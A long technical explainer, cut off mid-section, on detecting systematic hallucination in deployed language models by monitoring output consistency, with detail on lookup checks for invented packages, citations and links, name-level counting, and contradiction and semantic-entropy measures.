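# Detecting systematic hallucination in deployed language models by monitoring the consistency of their outputs

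## What systematic hallucination is and what an output monitor can see

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment to fit the text before it. Companies use these models in help desks, coding tools and search pages. The models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are outputs that state something false or unsupported as if it were established, in the same fluent tone as the rest of their text.

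A deployed model makes scattered errors all the time. It may also repeat the same kind of error because of a fault in the model, its system prompt, the software that looks up documents for it, or the software that serves it to users. Output monitoring is a way to find these repeated errors from the model's outputs. Software scores the answers as they go out, establishes which scores are normal, and raises an alarm when the scores change.

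### False compared with what

For questions of general knowledge, a short definition is enough. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Hallucination is harder to define when the model is also given a document. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because the reply contradicts the source, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not, because the reply is true.

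They solve this by requiring the judge to state three choices first: the reference world (the body of facts that counts as true), how much of that world the model could see, and a conflict policy (a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict). An answer is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. When a model summarises an earnings article, the article is the only authority, so a summary saying that the company beat expectations is a hallucination if, according to the article, it missed them. If a model is instead asked to answer from memory who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the authority is the Nobel record, and "Haruki Murakami" is a hallucination because Jon Fosse won.

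Liu and colleagues mark a claim as unknown if nobody can settle it, and do not count it as a hallucination. This is probably too lenient for an assistant that answers questions about a product. If the manual doesn't cover whether a setting takes effect before a restart, and the assistant states flatly that it does, the user will act on that answer. The definition above therefore includes unsupported statements as well as false ones.

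A model can make two kinds of error. Its claim can be false, whatever documents it had, or it can depart from the supplied documents, even if the claim happens to be true. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) uses the usual terms, factuality for agreement with the world and faithfulness for agreement with the source. Groundedness, a related term, is the degree to which the context supports the claims in an answer, so an answer fully grounded in an outdated manual can still be wrong.

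Research papers also use the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination, but their definitions vary. *HalluLens* (2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that conflicts with the model's training data, and objects to treating hallucination and factual error as the same thing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also counts conflict with external reality as extrinsic. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures. It also shapes what a monitor detects. For example, a monitor that compares answers only with the supplied pages will not flag errors that come from the pages themselves.

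### Random and systematic hallucination

Suppose a product automatically retries failed exports, and no setting turns this off. Users keep asking for one. One assistant gives each user a different setting name, such as `retry_off`, `export.retries.none` or `disable_auto_retry`. Another tells every user to set `export.retry_disable`. None of these settings exists, so a test that only counts wrong answers scores both assistants the same.

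The varying assistant produces random hallucinations, which are scattered and change in content when someone asks the same question again. The repeating assistant produces systematic hallucinations. Because these share a cause, they recur and cluster by topic, prompt type, time, software version or wording.

Both kinds occur in practice. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for a co-author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Soundslice, a sheet-music website, encountered the repeating kind. Holovaty (2025) recounts in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* that the site's error logs began to fill with screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing guitar tablature in plain text. When he tried ChatGPT himself, he found it telling people to import such tablature into Soundslice,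 a feature the site had never had and later added. He doesn't say how many conversations there were or why ChatGPT kept inventing this same feature, but a steady stream of users with the same false belief is hard to attribute to chance. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) reports a similar pattern in software, where many of the same invented package names recur across different models.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, put a number on the difference. They gave models multiple-choice questions under several equivalent prompts, for instance with the options in a different order, and computed for each question

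agreement = 1 − (probability that two randomly chosen prompts lead to different answers).

An answer counted as independent of the prompt if agreement reached 0.8. Answers with lower agreement counted as random, even when they were correct, because a correct answer that depends on the order of the options is partly luck. Llama3-8B and its instruction-tuned version both got a medical question about a pregnant patient wrong, and ordinary scoring treated the two errors as identical. But Llama3-8B changed its choice when the options were reordered, while the instruction-tuned version always picked tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy.

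The mix of errors also differed between tests of similar difficulty. Models scored roughly 25–30% on both TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, and Med-HALT, a medical set. Most errors on TruthfulQA were persistent, while errors on Med-HALT were random far more often. The models were all open, had at most 30 billion parameters, and dated from 2024 or earlier. They also only picked from lists of options, so these proportions are weak evidence about a current assistant writing free text, though the distinction between persistent and random errors does not depend on the models' age.

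Systematic hallucination matters in practice because it may be possible to fix. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building language-processing systems, notes that a systematic error has one cause, so one fix removes many failures, while random errors have no common cause and set the practical limit on how well the system can perform. The guide puts hallucinations in a third category that fits neither description, which seems too hasty. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers silent failures in one production system built on a language model, and in all four of its documented fabrication incidents the cause lay outside the model. The surrounding software had fed the model polluted context, such as error messages that had leaked into a cache or stale alerts left in the chat history, and the model produced a confident account based on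 it. Four incidents in one system are too few to estimate reliably how common this is, but they show that some hallucinations have an ordinary cause that an engineer can remove.

Identical wording often indicates a shared cause, but errors with different wording can share a cause too. If the search index for one product loses its pages, the assistant may guess a different setting name for each user, and each answer on its own will look like a random hallucination. The errors are still systematic, because one repair ends them all, and they show up as a higher error rate in one product area. Ganesh and colleagues saw a related effect when they added retrieval, which is software that finds relevant text and gives it to the model. Hallucinations fell overall, but many questions moved from persistent error to randomness. The researchers traced this to the retrieval step, which fetched different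 documents for different phrasings of the same question.

### Three meanings of "consistency"

Much of the confusion about monitoring comes from the word "consistency". In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the research and found that there is no agreed definition and that some definitions contradict each other. Three meanings matter for monitoring.

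- Agreement among repeated answers to one question. Someone asks again, in the same words or in a paraphrase, and compares what the answers mean. Semantic entropy, a measure of how widely repeated answers to one question differ in meaning, belongs here.
- Agreement of an answer with itself, with its context and with existing resources. Does the last paragraph contradict the first? Do the supplied pages support the claims? Does the setting appear in the product's list of settings?
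- Stability of these scores over time. This meaning comes from industrial quality control, where an inspector cares less about one bolt than about whether the machine still makes bolts the way it did last month.

The two assistants from the export example come out differently on each.

| Meaning of consistency | Varying assistant | Repeating assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among repeated answers | Low | Perfect |
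| Agreement with the list of real settings | None | None |
| Stability of scores over time | Stable, if it has always guessed | A jump on the day the fault starts, stable before and after |

A model's accuracy can also stay stable while its answers change. In the experiments by Ganesh and colleagues, Llama2-13B-Chat scored about 35% on Med-HALT with every prompt they used, but its answers to about 60% of the questions changed between prompts.

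A model that hallucinates systematically can give the same false answer every time it is asked a question. The monitor must therefore look across many outputs and judge them by something other than whether they agree with each other.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, aim to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked for the molecular target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. They distinguish this from cases where a model is consistently wrong because it learned from erroneous data, and state that their method does not help there. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found that open models sometimes give the same wrong answer in every one of many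 repeated samples, but they leave the causes to later work. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found confident hallucinations even on questions that the same model answers correctly under a different prompt.

### Monitoring as anomaly detection

Anomaly detection means learning a usual pattern from data and looking for departures from it. Banks use it on card payments. It has four steps when applied to a language model's answers.

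1. Score. Give each answer a number. The simplest score is 1 if the answer names a setting that the product lacks and 0 otherwise. Any automatic check that marks outputs as suspect is a detector, and the share of checked outputs that it marks is the flag rate.
2. Learn normal. Collect scores over a reference period, a stretch of time in which the system seems to be working properly, and record how much they vary. The resulting distribution is the baseline.
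3. Compare. Set new scores against the baseline, for the whole service and for separate slices of traffic, or strata, such as one product area.
4. Alarm. When the gap is larger than ordinary variation would explain, alert someone who can investigate.

Xie (2026) proposes essentially this workflow for deployed models in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, a position paper without experiments. Holovaty did something similar by eye, using his error log as the score.

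An output monitor works from the system's records of the prompt, the supplied context, the answer, and any reaction from the user or other software. Xie recommends building on these records and treating the model's internal calculations as optional, since they differ between models and deployers often can't access them. The records don't show whether an answer is true or what caused an error. An alarm therefore means only that scores have changed, and a fault that was present throughout the reference period won't trigger one because it is part of the baseline.

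*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives reasons to doubt that thorough testing before release could make monitoring unnecessary. Developers test mostly in controlled settings, real users behave in ways no tester foresaw, and a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. The system also changes after testing. When someone edits the instructions, rebuilds the document index or switches to a new version of the model, the test results describe a system that is no longer in use. But the report also calls the methods of monitoring, and even its vocabulary, nascent.

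In Xie's phrasing, checking each answer as it goes out is useful for determining "Is this answer good?", while monitoring is for determining "Has the system's behavior changed?"

### An invented deployment

Imagine a software company whose assistant answers 10,000 questions a day about its documentation, 500 in each of 20 product areas. Quick checks, such as looking up a setting name in a list, can run on every answer. Slower checks, such as having a person or a second model compare the answer with the manual, run on a sample of 500 answers a day, or 25 per area if the sample is proportional to traffic. If the true hallucination rate is 2%, there are 200 hallucinations a day, with 10 in each area and about 10 in the day's sample.

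Suppose a detector that could run on all traffic caught 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 3% of sound answers. On a normal day it would flag 160 hallucinations and 294 sound answers. Nearly two in three flags would be false, and the flag rate would be about 4.5%, more than twice the true hallucination rate. A person looking at any one flag would learn very little about the state of the system.

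Now suppose an update goes wrong in one product area, and 40 users a day who would have had a sound answer are told about `export.retry_disable` instead. Hallucinations in that area rise from 10 to 50 a day, or from 2% to 10%, but the rate across the whole service rises only from 2% to 2.4%. The daily sample of 500 now contains about 12 hallucinations instead of 10, a difference that chance alone often produces. Among the 25 sampled answers from the affected area, the expected number rises from 0.5 to 2.5. Each of the 40 new hallucinations looks like any of the 200 ordinary ones, but they all fall in one area, began on the same day and contain the same false name. A check that handles one answer at a time does not record these shared features.

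## Checking for references to things that do not exist

A lookup check extracts the names of things that each answer refers to, such as settings, software packages, web pages, journal articles, court cases, functions and tools, and searches for them in a list of what exists. For example, a program can check in a few milliseconds whether `export.retry_disable` is in the product's list of settings. The check needs no second model or repeated questions, and it works just as well when the model gives every user the same false name. This makes it a good detector to build first.

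Checking whether references exist catches only some hallucinations. An answer can name a real setting but describe it wrongly, or cite a real article that doesn't support the claim, and a lookup will catch neither error.

### How the check works

The check has four steps: extract the reference, normalise it, look it up, and record the result.

Some names are hard to extract. Setting names usually follow a pattern, such as lower-case words with dots between them, and a short search expression finds most of them. Python packages are harder because an import statement names a module, and the package that contains the module may have another name. For example, `import cv2` is correct code, but the user has to install `opencv-python`. An explicit install command would name the package, but Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, found such commands in only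 7% of the outputs they collected, so they also asked each model which packages its code needed. Modules that come with Python can also be mistaken for invented packages. According to *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), this mistake raises the measured hallucination rate by 2.8 to 9.4 percentage points.

Errors in extracting names can cause most of the alarms. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a tool that has a small model write Python code, checks the packages in it, and requests another attempt if one looks invented. An early version searched the whole answer, including the prose, and mistook words such as `github` and abbreviations such as `np` for package names. The model used up its attempts on 79% of prompts. That fell to 57% when the tool read only the code, and to 30% when the researchers added a table matching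 24 import names to their packages. These figures only roughly show the effect of each change, because the three prompt sets were not identical and other parts of the software changed too.

The extractor should also record how the answer uses the name, because a correct answer can mention something that does not exist. For example, a user may ask about `export.retry_disable` and the assistant may correctly reply that there is no such setting. The extractor should record whether the name appeared in the question or the supplied documents too, since the model may have copied it from there, and this helps when looking for the cause.

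Normalisation turns different spellings of a name into one form so that they can be matched against the list. For settings and packages, this mostly means removing capital letters, quotation marks and stray punctuation. One tester of Raj and Sahu's tool noticed that it treated `pandas.`, with the sentence's full stop, as a different package from `pandas`. Citations vary more, so an exact match is too strict. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares titles by the number of single-character edits between them and counts a similarity above 0.9 as a match, which allows a difference of one or two words in a long title. In that study, 0.4% of references from real papers scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of references written by language models.

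The lookup needs an authoritative list of what exists, such as the settings in the version the customer runs. A local copy is fast but goes out of date, so a name missing from it needs a live lookup before it counts as nonexistent.

Checking whether a reference exists has three possible results: found, not found, and could not check. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) describes a careful version of this check for packages. It looks up every name through two separate interfaces to each registry (the public catalogue from which developers install packages). A response code of 200 means that the package exists, 404 means that it is absent, and anything else, such as a timeout, counts as unknown. A name is confirmed absent only if both interfaces return 404 in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A live monitor can't wait that long, but it can flag a name provisionally and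 confirm it the next day.

Failed lookups should stay out of the rate:

false-reference rate = not found ÷ (found + not found)

Suppose the assistant's answers contain 2,000 links a day, 40 of them false, and a network fault stops the checker from testing 200 of the links. If the software records those 200 as "not found", the measured rate of false links jumps from 2% to almost 12%, and someone will waste time looking for a fault in the model. If it leaves them out, the rate stays at about 2%. The share of failed lookups should then have its own chart, because a checker that can't test any links will also raise no alarms about false ones.

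### Where lookups go wrong

Each kind of reference has its own ways of failing, in both directions.

| Reference | Where to look | Real, but not found | Found, but still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting or function | The product's list for the customer's version | Names from plug-ins, or newer than the list | A real setting that does something else |
| Tool that an assistant calls | The list of tools in that request | Rare | The right tool with invented inputs |
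| Software package | The public registry and the company's internal one | Private packages, import names | An invented name that someone has since registered |
| Web link | The page, then a web archive | Dead pages without an archived copy, sites that block programs | An error page that loads normally, a page on another subject |
| Citation | Several bibliographic indexes | Very new or obscure works, badly parsed entries | A real identifier next to an invented title |
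| Court case | A database of judgments | Unpublished or very recent decisions | A real case that decided something else |

An assistant can be right to recommend a company's private package to its staff even though the public registry returns 404, so the check also needs a list of internal packages. It is safer to check that list first and keep internal names out of public requests. As Churilov recounts, the security researcher Birsan showed in 2021 that if an outsider publishes a package under an internal name, package managers may silently install the outsider's version.

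No single index of publications is complete, so the software by Xu and colleagues searches several sources for each citation. It first tries its own store of earlier results, then DBLP (a computer-science bibliography) and Google Scholar, then a general web search. If all of these fail, a language model parses the reference again in case the first parser garbled the title, and the search restarts. They ran the software on 2.2 million citations in 56,381 published papers, and it flagged 2,530. A team of 16 people spent about a month checking the flagged citations by hand and confirmed that 739 were invalid, so roughly seven flags in ten were wrong.

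That doesn't make it a bad checker, because it flagged only about one citation in 900. Nearly all references in published papers are real, so a checker that very rarely fails to find a real reference can still flag more real references than fake ones. If a model invents half of its references, most flags from the same checker will be correct. A flag rate therefore has to be corrected for the checker's errors before it can be read as a hallucination rate, as "Building a baseline of normal outputs" explains.

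The hand check matters because a lookup can't be used to measure its own accuracy. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) labelled their test data by querying the Python registry, so a detector that flags every name missing from the registry gets a perfect score. They therefore do not treat that score as evidence of quality.

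### Invented software packages

Some of the best evidence on whether models repeat invented names comes from research on software packages. Spracklen and colleagues (USENIX Security 2025) gave 16 models programming requests in Python and JavaScript. About half the requests came from popular Stack Overflow questions, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The resulting 576,000 code samples yielded 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% were missing from the relevant language's registry. Commercial models averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%.

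Their rerun test matters more for monitoring than these averages. They took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ran each one 10 more times, and counted how often the original name came back. It came back more than once in 58% of cases, including 43% where it came back every time, and never came back in 39%. So the same models' invented packages included random and systematic hallucinations in similar proportions, with relatively few in between.

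These percentages may not apply to a deployed assistant. The test used older models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and CodeLlama, and repeated each prompt word for word. Real users phrase the same question in many ways, and a model that repeats an invented name when the prompt is identical may not repeat it when the prompt is paraphrased.

Churilov ran the same prompts in April 2026 on five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Churilov published the results in May and replaced the figures in November after checking every name against the live registries. Across 199,840 answers, the models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names, about the same rate as the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, was no worse than the others.

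The revision also shows that the measured rates depend on how the check is built. Earlier versions had 3,445 candidate names, and the revision kept only 2,282 of them. It removed mainly fragments of code and file paths, names that no registry would accept, import names of real packages, and packages that already existed when the model recommended them. The measured rates fell by about a fifth, although the answers were the same.

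The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Of the package names GPT-5.4-mini gave, 5.02% were invented, the highest rate among the models tested. But only 2.15% of its answers contained an invented name, the lowest rate, because it declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. A monitor that tracks only the share of answers with invented names would show an improvement whenever the model refuses more often.

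The five models had 104 invented names in common. These are fewer than 5% of the distinct invented names, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 times that a model gave an invented name, or 42%. Each shared name appeared 26 times on average, and each of the others fewer than two times. A name shared by five models must appear at least five times by definition, but 26 is far above that minimum. The repeats mostly come from different requests, because each model answered each prompt once and most of the affected answers contained a single invented name. This is closer to what a monitor would encounter than the rerun test, in which the wording never changed.

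Churilov suggests that the models may share these names because they learned from the same web pages, some of which use an informal name for a package, or because they extend a naming convention too far. More than half of the shared names differ by one character from the name of a registered package. Under either explanation, switching to another provider's model wouldn't remove the shared names.

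Most other invented names change with the model. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the distinct names were each produced by only one of their 16 models. In the replication, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented names at similar rates (3.6% and 4.1%), but only about 18% of their combined invented names came from both models. Some of that difference is due to chance, because rerunning the same model would also produce some new names. A team running a monitor should still expect many unfamiliar false names after a model upgrade, even if the total hardly changes.

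Hillah and colleagues found a much lower rate on ordinary programming tasks. They gave each of six models 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of Python exercises that use mainstream libraries. The only unresolved names in the 1,134 answers were `cv2` and `dateutil`, both import names of real packages, so the true count was zero. Churilov's rates for Python would predict an invented name in 44 to 67 of those answers. The prompts probably explain much of the difference, since BigCodeBench tasks steer the model towards well-known libraries. The two studies also counted differently, because Hillah and colleagues read only import statements while Churilov also read install commands. A published rate is therefore a poor guide to the normal rate for a particular product.

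### When an invented name becomes real

A registry lookup can no longer detect a hallucinated package name once someone registers it. In a practice known as slopsquatting, attackers can ask a model for code, collect the package names that don't exist, and publish malicious packages under those names. The monitor's count for each registered name then drops to zero, which looks like a fix, but the model still recommends the name and users can now install the malicious package.

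Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's data, someone had registered 25 about six months later. At least one had carried malware, which the JavaScript registry then removed. Registrations can also be harmless, since researchers and defenders sometimes reserve names to keep attackers away. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. The registry keeps a placeholder package for 13 of these, so a simple lookup would find them.

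Raj and Sahu report a far higher figure in their August 2026 study. They wrote 300 Python requests and ran them on Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.3 70B as a fallback. Their checker flagged 179 package names, about half of which were already in the Python registry. A second detector had flagged the registered names because their registry entries looked suspicious, judging mainly by the number of maintainers and whether the entries linked to a code repository.

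A registry lookup alone would have passed half of what their full checker flagged, but this doesn't show that attackers have registered half of all invented names. Of the roughly 90 flags on registered names, 36 were for `pil` and 10 for `faiss`. Both closely match the import names of well-known projects (Pillow and Faiss), so more than half of these flags concern lookalikes of familiar names that the model put in the wrong place. About a third of the prompts were also deliberate traps.

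The two studies also count different things. Churilov counted a name as invented only if no package had that name when the model gave it, then measured how many of those names later gained one. Raj and Sahu looked at every suspicious package in the registry on the day they checked, however old. An invented name that someone registered in 2025 would be missing from Churilov's 1% and could be part of Raj and Sahu's half.

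A monitor can store the date on which each false name first appeared, so that registering the name later doesn't automatically clear it. The monitor can then compare the package's creation date with the stored date and keep the name on a watch list until a person has reviewed it. For names registered before the monitor started, the registry entry gives weaker evidence. Hillah and colleagues assign a probability of 0.98 to a flag when the name is absent from the registry, but only 0.30 when the package exists, is less than about six months old and has no named author. They chose 0.30 by judgement and intend it as a reason to investigate, since many legitimate new projects fit the same description.

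A reference to something that does not exist can become correct later. For example, Soundslice eventually added the tablature import feature that ChatGPT had hallucinated, which made the same answer true from then on. The record should therefore keep the lookup result from the time the model gave its answer.

### Invented citations and court cases

Models invent citations more often than packages, at least when working from memory. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and found that between 14% and 95% of the references were invented, depending on the model. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in medicine, between 10.2% and 98.4% of a model's responses contained a fabricated reference. For the study's five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of responses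 were correct in every detail. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of all 26, but it answered only about half the time.

Researchers in both studies asked the models for references directly, and the models in the biomedical study had no web search. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) argues that earlier studies didn't establish whether models cite sources without being asked, and it includes a condition with no such request. An assistant that seldom cites anything may produce few false references a day, even if many of the references it gives on request are false.

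It is less clear whether invented citations repeat the way invented package names do. The biomedical study compared the models' fabrications with false references already circulating in the literature and found that the models generally produced new ones, so a list of known fakes would catch little. But this comparison doesn't measure how often a model repeats its own inventions. Alkaissi and McFarlane found partial repetition in an early test in 2023. ChatGPT gave them five references with nonexistent titles and, when asked again, returned the same titles with different years and PubMed numbers (identifiers in the main medical index). A monitor that compares whole citations would count ten separate errors, while one that compares titles would count five, each occurring twice.

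Those PubMed numbers belonged to real but unrelated papers. A check that only tests whether the identifier exists would have passed all of these references, so the check also has to confirm that the title and the identifier lead to the same record.

The best-known example of harm is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York court sanctioned a lawyer whose brief contained cases that ChatGPT had made up. In 2024, Dahl and colleagues measured legal hallucination using federal court cases and found rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. These models are now very old. The rates were lowest for the Supreme Court and highest for district courts, which is a reason to monitor each level of court separately.

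### Invented links

Web search doesn't entirely prevent false links, though it should make them rare, because the model can copy an address from a page the search found. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links from 10 search-equipped systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. When a page failed to load, the paper checked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A dead link counted as stale if the archive had a copy, which meant the page had once existed, and as invented otherwise. Between 5% and 18% of links were dead, and between 3% and 13% of all links counted as invented.

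Separating stale links from invented ones can help diagnose why links are dead. About 10.1% of the links from OpenAI's deep research agent were dead, but about two thirds of those had archived copies, which marks them as stale. That would fit a search index full of outdated pages, which a fresher index could fix. Four other OpenAI models had dead links but no stale ones, which would fit a model that writes addresses from memory. These explanations are plausible but unconfirmed, because the researchers couldn't inspect the systems and each of the four models had only about 18 to 35 dead links.

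Blocked pages are the largest practical problem. Many publishers refuse requests from programs, and in a second test, on expert questions, 7% to 17% of links returned such a refusal. Rao and colleagues opened 600 uncheckable links in a full browser and found that 89% were live or behind a paywall or similar barrier. A single website can distort the measurement. About 18% of GPT-5.1's links led to Reddit, which limits automated requests. The model's share of dead links was 8.5% with the Reddit links counted as live, and would have been 26.7% if all of them had been counted as dead.

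Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they left out most of the links they couldn't check. This is doubtful for invented links, since a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as invented. The error matters less in a monitor as long as it stays constant, because a rise in the rate still means that something has changed.

The rates also varied by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.0% of links were dead in answers about mathematics and 17.4% in answers about healthcare. If an assistant gets more medical questions, its overall rate will rise even if the system has no fault.

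### Counting by name

Suppose a small fault in the invented deployment puts `export.retry_disable` into 30 of the day's 10,000 answers. The detector described earlier flags about 454 answers on a normal day, and that number commonly varies by about 20 by chance, so a day with 484 flags wouldn't stand out. But the number of answers containing `export.retry_disable` would rise from 0 to 30.

The difference arises because the total includes every ordinary error and false flag, while the count for any single made-up name is normally zero. The package studies suggest that this is realistic, because most invented names appear only once or twice and a small group appears repeatedly.

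To count by name, the monitor needs a record for each reference that it couldn't find. A useful record contains:

- the normalised name and the original spelling
- the time, the product area and the type of prompt
- the versions of the model, the instructions and the document index
- whether the name was already in the question or the supplied documents
- the conversation it came from

The monitor should count separate conversations. Otherwise, one frustrated user who asks the same question 30 times can produce the same count as 30 users with the same problem. An answer that repeats a name five times should count only once.

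The fourth item helps separate causes. If a blog post recommends a setting that doesn't exist, users will start asking about it by name, and the assistant may answer as if it exists. In the stress test by Hillah and colleagues, the prompts themselves named obscure or invented libraries, and the models imported them. The count for such a name can rise quickly with no change to the model or the software around it.

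Some products run the lookup before the answer goes out and have the model correct itself. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a link checker as a tool, its share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. But a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, and some of them reached the final answers. When the correction works well, a monitor that reads only the finished answers would lose most of its evidence. It should also log the rejected names, because a sudden rise in rejections can reveal a fault that users haven't yet noticed.

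When a monitor tracks thousands of names, some will repeat by chance, so a repeated name needs a significance test before anyone treats it as proof of a shared cause. The section "Telling a systematic fault from random errors after an alarm" explains how to do this. Counting by name also misses a fault that produces a different name for each user, as a search index with missing pages can do. Each name then has a count of one, so the monitor also needs to track the total number of names that cannot be found in each product area.

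## Measuring contradictions within and between answers

A lookup can confirm that a setting exists, but it can't check a claim such as "the change takes effect without a restart" unless there is a list of settings that need one. A contradiction check doesn't need a list, because it compares the claim with other text from the same assistant, such as the rest of the answer, a second answer to the same question, or an earlier answer to another user. If two statements contradict each other, at least one is false. But the check misses false statements that agree with each other, and this causes most of the weaknesses of these methods.

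### Contradictions inside one answer

Software, usually a language model, first splits the answer into claims that each state one thing. An entailment model then takes the claims in pairs and judges whether one supports the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Suppose an answer starts with the claim that a new batch size takes effect immediately and ends with an instruction to restart the server to apply it. The entailment model should mark this pair as a contradiction, but it can't determine which claim is false.

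An answer with n claims has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so 8 claims give 28 pairs and 20 claims give 190. A small entailment model can check these with little compute. Farquhar and colleagues tested one called DeBERTa-large alongside general-purpose language models such as GPT-3.5. Either kind needs the user's question as input as well as the sentences, because an answer like "Paris" is a claim only when paired with a question such as "What is the capital of France?" The claims also have to keep their conditions when the software splits the answer. "Restart the server on version 3" and "version 4 needs no restart" are compatible, but they will look like a contradiction if the software drops the version numbers.

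Checking an answer for internal contradictions finds few hallucinations, because a model writes each sentence to fit the ones before it. An assistant that has invented the setting `export.retry_disable` may then give its default value and the file it belongs in without contradicting itself. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how false claims follow one another in long answers from the Qwen3 family of open models. A false claim made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be false in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.71 times as likely in one with 8 billion. The effect also appeared when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed true and false claims, so difficult topics alone don't explain it.

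A low rate of internal contradictions is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is working properly. A sudden rise is more informative. For example, the search could have started returning pages from two product versions, with the model repeating both. The next section covers a separate check, which compares the answer directly with those pages.

### Disagreement among repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) does this and measures how consistent the answers are. Cherif (2026) explains in *HalluScan* that invented content tends to vary from one answer to the next, while content the model knows reliably tends to stay the same. Different versions of SelfCheckGPT measure consistency using shared words, the similarity of the sentences' numerical representations, or the probability that an entailment model gives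 to a contradiction. Shared words are a poor guide for short technical answers, because "needs a restart" and "needs no restart" differ by only one word.

Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning before it measures how much they vary. Farquhar and colleagues compute it in three steps.

1. Generate ten answers to the same question. They set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its choice of words, to 1.
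2. Take the answers in turn. If an answer and the first member of an existing group each entail the other, the answer joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new one.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

The formula is

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. This version needs only the text of the answers. The original version also uses the probability that the model gave to each answer, and the two performed about equally well.

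Suppose a user asks how to turn off automatic retries, and the software generates ten answers. Five recommend `export.retry_disable`, three say that the product has no such setting, and two suggest editing a file. The semantic entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would score ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If all ten answers recommended `export.retry_disable`, they would form one group with a share of 1, and the score would be 0, the same as for ten correct answers.

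The grouping step sometimes separates answers that agree. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The software put these in different groups because the year doesn't entail the exact date, so the correct answer looked like a hallucination. A monitor for product documentation would have the same problem whenever only some answers include an optional detail.

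The number of repeated answers also has to stay fixed, because the highest possible score is 2.30 with ten answers but 1.61 with five. If an operator halves the number to save money, scores will fall even though the assistant hasn't changed.

Long answers are harder to compare because two correct answers to a broad question may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split each long answer into claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They then generated three new answers to each question and computed the entropy of those answers and the original claim. In a test on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

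If the assistant looks up documents, the operator also has to decide which steps to repeat for each new answer. Reusing the documents from the first answer measures only the variation that comes from the model. Running the search again also captures any variation in the search results, but an identical query will often return the same pages.

### Disagreement across wordings and users

Changing the prompt can reveal errors that repeating the same prompt misses. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts, then asked them again with different text around them, such as a request to be truthful or a message from a hesitant user. The models then got about 4% to 14% of these questions wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when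 the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

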